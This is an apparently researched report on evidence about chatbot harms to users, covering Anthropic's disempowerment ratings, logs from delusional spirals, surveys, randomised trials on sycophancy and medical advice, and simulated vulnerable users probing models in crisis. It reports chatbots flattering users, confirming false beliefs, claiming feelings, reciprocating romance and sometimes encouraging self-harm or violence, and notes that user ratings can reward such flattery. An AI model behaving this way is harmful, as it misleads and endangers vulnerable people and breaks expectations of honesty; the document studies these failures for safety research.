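One Claude model screened out conversations where the question hardly arose, such as technical work. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Anthropic gives the example of a user who fears they have a rare disease because of common symptoms. The rating for distorted beliefs is "none" if Claude says that many conditions cause these symptoms and suggests seeing a doctor, and "severe" if it confirms the user's diagnosis without caveats. The table shows approximate rates from Anthropic's summary.

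| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 50 | 1 in 110 | 1 in 6,000 |

When users' beliefs were at risk, Claude usually agreed too strongly with something the user had proposed, using words such as "CONFIRMED". It seldom invented the false claim itself. When users' actions were at risk, it often wrote complete messages for them to send to partners or family members. Some of its romantic advice specified how many hours to wait before replying.

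Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential had become real. In 0.048 per cent of conversations (about 720 in the sample), users appeared to have adopted a false belief and, in some cases, acted on it by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In 0.018 per cent (about 270), they appeared to have taken an action that didn't reflect their values. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it, writing "it wasn't me".

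Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, because people may never return to tell Claude that they regret something. That is plausible, but false alarms would make the estimates too high. When they compared the model's ratings with human ones, more than 95 per cent were within one level. An error of one level matters a great deal for the rarest category, severe potential for distorted actions. Moderate potential was more than 50 times as common, so wrongly rating just 2 per cent of the moderate conversations as severe would produce as many severe ratings as the study found.

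### Ratings and exposure

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. The thumbs-up rate fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but it stayed high when they had adopted a false belief. A person who still believes the claim has no reason to rate the conversation poorly. A developer that trains a model on such ratings could therefore reward the behaviour it wants to prevent, much as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update.

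The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the rise came from changes in Claude, in its users, or in which users leave ratings.

They calculated that an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort users' beliefs, if its rate matched Claude's. The chance for any one conversation is below one in 1,000, but a developer deciding how many reviewers to hire needs the daily total.

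However, the rate may not apply to other products. About 8 per cent of Claude conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind. The figure was less than 1 per cent for software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use. A companion app whose users talk mostly about relationships could therefore have a much higher overall rate than Claude, even if it used the same model.

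### Logs from people who described delusional spirals

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied people who already believed a chatbot had harmed them. Nineteen people, or their families, supplied logs containing 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Many came through the Human Line Project, a support group, and some had appeared in news reports. The researchers excluded logs without evidence of delusions, so all 19 participants showed delusions because of how the sample was chosen.

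After reading samples of the logs, the researchers defined 28 codes for what a message might contain, such as a claim that the chatbot is conscious. A Gemini model then checked each message for the relevant codes, using the three messages before it as context.

A study of 19 users' chatbot logs found signs of delusional thinking in 15.5 per cent of the users' messages. All 19 treated the chatbot as a person, and at least 15 expressed romantic interest in it. About half the logs included new pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light.

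More than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages contained sycophancy. In 37.5 per cent, the chatbot told users that they or their ideas had great significance, and in 21.2 per cent it claimed or implied that it had feelings or consciousness. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within the next three messages. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after romantic messages. Affection may keep people talking, or people already attached to a chatbot may write more romantic messages and stay longer.

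When messages concerned suicide or self-harm, the chatbots discouraged such acts or suggested outside help in 56.4 per cent of cases, and encouraged or assisted them in 9.9 per cent. They discouraged violence against others in only 16.7 per cent of cases. The paper gives two figures for how often they encouraged such violence, 33.3 per cent and 17 per cent. The lower figure may be an error, since it is nearly the same as the figure for discouragement.

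These percentages rest on 69 messages about suicide or self-harm and 82 about violence. The model had flagged 81 and 133 respectively, but two researchers read them all and rejected 12 and 51. So 38 per cent of the flags for violence were wrong, even in logs from people in serious trouble. The error rate could well be higher in ordinary conversations, where real threats are rarer. Reading the flagged messages also could not reveal any that the model had missed.

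The study has no comparison logs from people who came to no harm, so it can describe delusional spirals but can't show which messages predict them. An ordinary tutoring session might also score highly on some of the sycophancy codes, because a good tutor encourages students and restates what they have said. Later work by the same team, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *We need to know more about how AI is affecting mental health*, suggests that a user often starts a delusion and the chatbot then acts as "a flywheel" that keeps it going.

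*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed a larger collection of 185 reports from affected people or others who knew them. Only 18.4 per cent cited emotional support or mental health as a reason for using a chatbot. These reports aren't a random sample either, but they are a reason not to limit safeguards to conversations that begin with a user asking for support.

### What users report in surveys

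Surveys can reach people who have no complaints. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 people chosen to represent US adults. It found that 34 per cent used chatbots for health, including 15 per cent who used them to help decide whether to see a doctor. KFF (2026), a health research organisation, had earlier found that 32 per cent had used AI for health information or advice in the past year.

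In Kikuchi and colleagues' survey, 47 per cent of people who used chatbots for health information found it extremely or very helpful, 48 per cent somewhat helpful and 5 per cent unhelpful. People can judge whether an answer was quick and clear, but often can't judge whether it was right. For example, before the bleeding began, the pharmacy's customer might well have called the answer about naproxen very helpful.

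A survey of this size would also miss rare harms. Thirty-four per cent of US adults is roughly 90 million people. If chatbot answers seriously injured one in 10,000 of them each year, that would be 9,000 people. The survey included about 1,200 people who used chatbots for health, so it would most likely have reached none of the injured.

Young people report similar satisfaction with emotional support from chatbots. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* reports that 19.2 per cent of adolescents and young adults had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and that 91.7 per cent of those found the advice at least somewhat helpful. Most had told nobody they used one, which is another reason psychiatric records may miss cases.

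A British poll commissioned by the charity Mental Health UK did include questions about harm. The Independent reports that 37 per cent of the 2,000 people polled had used a chatbot for their mental health or wellbeing. The table combines figures for those users from two articles titled *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*, one from Mental Health UK and the other from Healthcare Management.

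| Reported benefit | Share of users | Reported harm | Share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found chatbots beneficial | 66% | Received harmful information about suicide | 11% |
| Felt less alone | 27% | Symptoms of psychosis began or got worse | 11% |
| Avoided a possible crisis | 20% | Self-harm or suicidal thoughts began | 9% |

The psychosis figure seems too high. Eleven per cent of 37 per cent is about 4 per cent of everyone polled, but only about 1 per cent of adults or fewer have a psychotic disorder in a given year. Some respondents may have been describing milder experiences. Others may have ticked the box carelessly, and when an experience is rare, a few careless answers can account for most of the positive replies. It is also hard to verify the reports from the 20 per cent who said they avoided a crisis, because nobody knows what would have happened to them without a chatbot. Subtracting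 the harms from the benefits would not give a net effect, since one person could report both.

### What outsiders can check

| Figures | What is public | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's weekly percentages | Definitions in outline and the results | The multiplication, but not the percentages |
| Anthropic's disempowerment rates | The classification instructions and results | How the same method performs on other conversations |
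| Moore and colleagues' message counts | The codes, software and analysis data, but not the full logs | The calculations and how the codes work on other logs |
| Kikuchi and colleagues' survey | The questions, detailed responses and methods | The results, by running a new survey |

Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers through secure repositories. These records would help researchers study how harm develops, but to check OpenAI's percentages they would also need a random sample of conversations that OpenAI's system had not flagged.

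Even with full access, an auditor would have to read a lot of conversations. If OpenAI's estimate is right, about seven of 10,000 randomly chosen users would show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. An auditor who found seven could conclude only that the true rate was probably between 0.03 and 0.14 per cent, or about 225,000 to 1.15 million people a week.

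## Experiments with people and simulated users

An auditor could read every conversation and still not know how the users would have fared without the assistant. An experiment can estimate this by randomly assigning people to different assistants or to none. If the groups are large, random assignment makes them similar at the start in health, mood and everything else, so a clear difference at the end is very likely an effect of the assistant.

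### Medical self-assessment with a chatbot

In a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, Bean and colleagues asked 1,298 members of the British public to assess medical problems. The team and a group of doctors had written ten scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding on the brain, according to The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients*. Participants had to name the likely condition and decide what to do, such as ringing their family doctor or going to an urgent clinic. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group could use anything else, such as an internet search.

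The models identified the condition 94.9 per cent of the time when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People using the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action less than 44 per cent of the time. Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* reports that they did no better than the control group on either measure.

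Both the chatbots and their users contributed to the failures. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that the models gave inaccurate and inconsistent information. Free Malaysia Today's *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds* (2026) adds that some users struggled to interpret the options a chatbot offered, and that others misunderstood or ignored its advice. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) notes that a typical test starts from a tidy summary of the patient's story, whereas a real patient first has to work out what to mention. The Swiss patient who left the word "stroke" out of his question had this problem.

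The trial shows that these chatbots gave people no advantage over their usual methods, but not that the chatbots did harm. The participants were also acting out a scenario, and someone with a real headache might question the chatbot more persistently or be too frightened to think clearly.

All three models are now old, and the evidence on newer ones comes mainly from tests without human participants. Results from such tests depend heavily on the test format. An earlier study reported that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6 per cent of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) partly repeated that study on five leading models and found that accuracy rose by 6.4 percentage points when the questions read like a patient's own messages. Forcing a model to answer with a single letter from A to D caused some of the failures.

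Newer models may also ask better questions, though not reliably. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on simulated patients who requested, for example, an appointment or a prescription. The share of conversations with acceptable triage ranged from 32 per cent for the weakest models to 88 per cent for the strongest. A common failure was to carry out the request without first asking about symptoms. If the models in Bean and colleagues' study failed in the same way, they contributed to the participants' poor results.

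### Four weeks of daily conversation

Loneliness and dependence develop too slowly to measure in a single session. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice. Seven of the researchers were at MIT and four at OpenAI.

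The table gives the differences at the end of the trial, adjusted for each person's starting score. The loneliness scale runs from 1 to 4 and the other two from 1 to 5.

| Comparison | Who decided | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | Chance | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice instead of text | Chance | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
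| Personal topics instead of free choice | Chance | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| More time per day | The participant | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

The effects in the first three rows are tiny, at most about a tenth of a point. Fang and colleagues also adjusted them for the time people spent, which the type of chatbot had itself changed. Participants with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. A person who spent six minutes a day was therefore typical of the engaging-voice group but an unusually keen user of text, so comparing people who spent equal time undoes some of the randomisation. The clearest causal finding is that the engaging voice increased daily use by about 40 per cent compared with text.

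The last row is a correlation. Heavier users ended the month lonelier and more dependent, and they socialised less. But participants chose how long to talk, and a bad fortnight at work could make someone both lonelier and more inclined to open ChatGPT.

Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did time spent with other people. Fang and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, so they could not rule out holidays or the season as the cause, or determine whether using ChatGPT makes people more or less lonely than not using it. Their trial also provides little evidence about extreme use. The heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day, whereas some of the psychiatric patients in the case reports had talked to a chatbot through the night.

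### Advice that takes the user's side

Researchers can study sycophancy more quickly, because they can instruct a model to agree with users. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how often 11 models sided with users without that instruction. An earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lists the models: GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-7B, three Llama models and two from Mistral.

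One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask who was at fault. The forum's readers had found the writer at fault in every post, but on average the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases. The models could answer only with one of the forum's two verdicts, so they could not give the mixed reply an assistant might offer in conversation.

Another test used 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work. Among replies that took a clear side, 47 per cent approved of the act. A typical model took a clear side in only 1,432 replies, or 22 per cent of the total, so explicit approval made up roughly one reply in ten. Many of the rest were neutral or helped without comment.

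Cheng and colleagues ran three randomised experiments with a total of 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a Reddit dispute and read a reply that either backed them or said they were wrong. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own for eight turns with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat the user's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

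| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or machine-like tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply credited to a human or an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, discussed live | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The percentages compare people who received agreement with people who received criticism. Repair meant apologising, doing something to improve matters or changing one's own behaviour. In messages to the other person, 50 per cent of those who had received agreement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of those who had received criticism. A friendly tone made no difference to these judgements. Telling people that an AI had written the reply made no difference either, so an "AI-generated" label would be a weak safeguard.

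The effects were smallest in the most realistic experiment, where willingness to repair differed by half a point on a seven-point scale. That experiment also provides the least evidence about harm, because Cheng and colleagues asked for ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes. Nobody judged who was at fault, so some of the participants who became less willing to apologise may not have done anything wrong.

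Participants rated the agreeable replies higher for quality and trust, and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would return. These experimental results support what OpenAI learned from its withdrawn GPT-4o update, that users' approval can reward flattery.

### Flattery compared with neutral advice

Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The half-point difference could therefore mean that agreement made people less willing to apologise, that criticism made them more willing, or both.

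Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, worked with two members of Cheng's team to fill this gap. They made a neutral assistant by using a second model call to remove approving phrases from its replies. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic assistant did not make users blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one conversation with the neutral assistant did. This makes it more likely that criticism accounted for some of the difference in the earlier result, but it does not refute that result, because blame and willingness to apologise are different measures.

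Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people, including a group that used no AI. The other participants had 12 sessions with an assistant, in which they discussed questionable decisions such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Those with the sycophantic assistant rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among those with the neutral assistant. The sycophantic group did not spend less time with other people or become less humble about their own opinions. The difference in satisfaction was small, and the researchers had registered this measure as exploratory. But the difference appeared in ordinary adults after only three weeks, and it was no worse among people with weak social ties.

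Letting users choose their assistant may not prevent this effect. When 500 people tried sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants without labels, 54.6 per cent picked the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

All of these experiments used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which predates the withdrawn update. The model's age matters less here than in the medical trial, because the researchers set its attitude through instructions. A newer model told to agree with everything might well affect people in much the same way. Newer models may differ, though, in how often they flatter users without being told to.

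Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, examined replies from ten newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, but had the models rate their own and one another's replies. They also asked about 1,000 people to rate prepared replies at five levels, from critical to gushing. Trust rose as the replies became more supportive, then fell when the praise became excessive. This is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' finding, since an approving reply can earn more trust than a condemning one even if milder approval would earn still more. It also suggests that developers can cut the most extreme flattery without losing users' trust.

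Sycophantic advice may also be better than no advice. In an experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), the standard model was measurably sycophantic, yet people who consulted it made more accurate choices where a right answer existed. Their opinions also converged, though less so when the model was made more sycophantic. The paper acknowledges that the result may not hold for politics or conflicts between groups, and a quarrel with a sister may be closer to those than to a question with a right answer.

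### Simulated users with psychiatric vulnerabilities

No ethics committee would let researchers assign a person with psychosis to an assistant that might confirm their delusions. A language model can simulate that person instead, as one simulated the patients in MATRIX. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in SIM-VAIL, a test of how mental-health risk develops over a conversation.

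They combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six aims, such as having a belief confirmed or getting permission for something risky. Each of the 30 characters talked to nine models three times, making 810 conversations of up to ten turns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users, with instructions to stay in character while trying to draw out an unsafe reply. Claude models also scored the replies on 13 kinds of risk, including overall concerning behaviour, which they rated from 1 to 10.

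Scores were highest for psychosis and mania and lowest for obsessive-compulsive disorder. They tended to rise as conversations went on, most steeply for psychosis and mania. Weilnhammer and colleagues attribute the rise to a loop in which support that would suit most people reinforces the user's particular difficulty. For example, constant warmth can deepen the dependence of someone who fears abandonment. Scores were lower when simulated users without a vulnerability pursued the same six aims.

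The design may have exaggerated the rise. The simulated user kept pressing for an unsafe reply, and the conversation ended early once the simulated user classified a reply as unsafe. Many conversations therefore stopped right after an apparently unsafe reply, while a real user might have changed the subject or left.

Weilnhammer and colleagues tested whether earlier replies influence later ones by continuing 482 conversations from the first seriously concerning reply in two versions. One version kept that reply and the other replaced it with a safer one. After the safer reply, the models' next five replies scored about 0.4 points lower on average on a ten-point scale. This is good evidence that one bad reply makes others more likely, although the improvement was modest.

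Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score for concerning behaviour, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02. Grok 4 had the highest. Newer versions generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Since Claude models played the users and scored the results, the researchers repeated Sonnet 4.5's test with GPT-5 in both roles, and its score rose to 1.9. They took this as ruling out favouritism, because 1.9 is still below 3.02. But they did not retest the other models this way, so the two scores come from tests with different models playing the users and scoring the results.

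Twenty-seven clinicians gave 488 ratings of individual replies. The correlation between a clinician's rating and the automated judge's was 0.49, compared with 0.41 between two clinicians. The automated judge is therefore about as good as one more clinician, but clinicians disagree a good deal about what counts as concerning. Averages over hundreds of conversations deserve more confidence than the score of any one reply.

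### Companion apps and general assistants in a crisis

SIM-VAIL tested models through their programming interfaces, without the instructions, memory and filters that a product adds. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) instead tested the public versions of six products, including two companion apps, Character.AI and Replika. Most of the team worked at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority.

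They created six characters, from a teenage boy to an elderly widow, with backgrounds and speech typical of Singapore. Each appeared at two stages of a suicidal crisis, first thinking about suicide and then planning it. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, played the characters in 960 conversations of 20 turns. GPT-5.4 then checked every reply for nine harmful behaviours, such as validating a harmful belief, discouraging contact with other people or giving information about methods, and could flag a reply for more than one.

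| Product | Conversations with five or more flags | Average flags per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% | 15.1 |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% | 17.4 |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 12.0 |
| Replika | 76.7% | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | About 4.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | 1.4 |

The "Therapist" character had the highest share of heavily flagged conversations, which is troubling because a person in crisis might pick it for its name. Even the two best products had at least one flag in almost half of their conversations.

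The products differed most once the simulated user had a plan. The share of heavily flagged conversations fell from 23.3 to 10.0 per cent for GPT-5.5 but rose from 65 to 100 per cent for Grok. Replika's average rose from 6 to 18 flags per conversation. GPT-5.5 had also done much better in Peart and colleagues' test when the signs of distress appeared together, so it may respond better to obvious danger.

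Chatbots that recognised the crisis did not always respond safely, as Rein and colleagues had also found. Grok recognised the risk in 85 per cent of its conversations, but nearly as many contained five or more flags. Companion apps often responded without judgement but seldom referred the user to help.

The evidence that GPT-5.4 scored these conversations correctly is weaker than the evidence for SIM-VAIL's judge. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the behaviours and mostly approved them, but their review did not test how GPT-5.4 applied them. Only four accepted the definition of "substituting professional care", the behaviour that increased most in companion apps between the two stages. Liao and colleagues revised the definitions after this feedback.

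Modest scoring errors could not explain the difference between 10 and 90 per cent, though they could easily change the order of products with similar scores. The result is also more credible because the judge was an OpenAI model and still gave Claude the fewest flags, as SIM-VAIL's Claude judge had done with an earlier version. Both studies put Grok among the worst.

### Severe harm and the size of a trial

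Simulations can test situations that trials with people must avoid, but they measure only what the assistant says. A simulated user can't stop taking medicine, lose a night's sleep or ring a friend, and its next message is a language model's prediction of what such a person would write. Clinicians found SIM-VAIL's conversations realistic, rating only 1 per cent of the exchanges as clearly artificial. But that does not show how a real person would have acted on them, and neither SIM-VAIL nor the companion-app study connects its scores to anyone's health. The University of Oxford also warns that SIM-VAIL's results should not be read as showing how often such conversations occur in ordinary use, because the simulated users were meant to provoke failures.

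A trial with real people would need to be very large to measure the worst outcomes. If one user in 10,000 had a psychotic episode in a given month and a sycophantic assistant doubled that risk (both figures are invented), researchers would need about 235,000 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The trial by Fang and colleagues had 981 participants in total. It could detect small changes in loneliness because every participant has a loneliness score, whereas almost nobody has a psychotic episode.

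A large developer has enough users for such a study and could run it without giving anyone a worse assistant than they already had. It could give a new safeguard to a randomly chosen half of its users a month before the rest. Delaying a safeguard already known to work would be hard to defend, but companies often release changes in stages anyway. The developer would still see only the conversations. To learn whether fewer people ended up in hospital, it would need users' permission to link their accounts to medical records, and the people who agreed might not be the ones at greatest risk.
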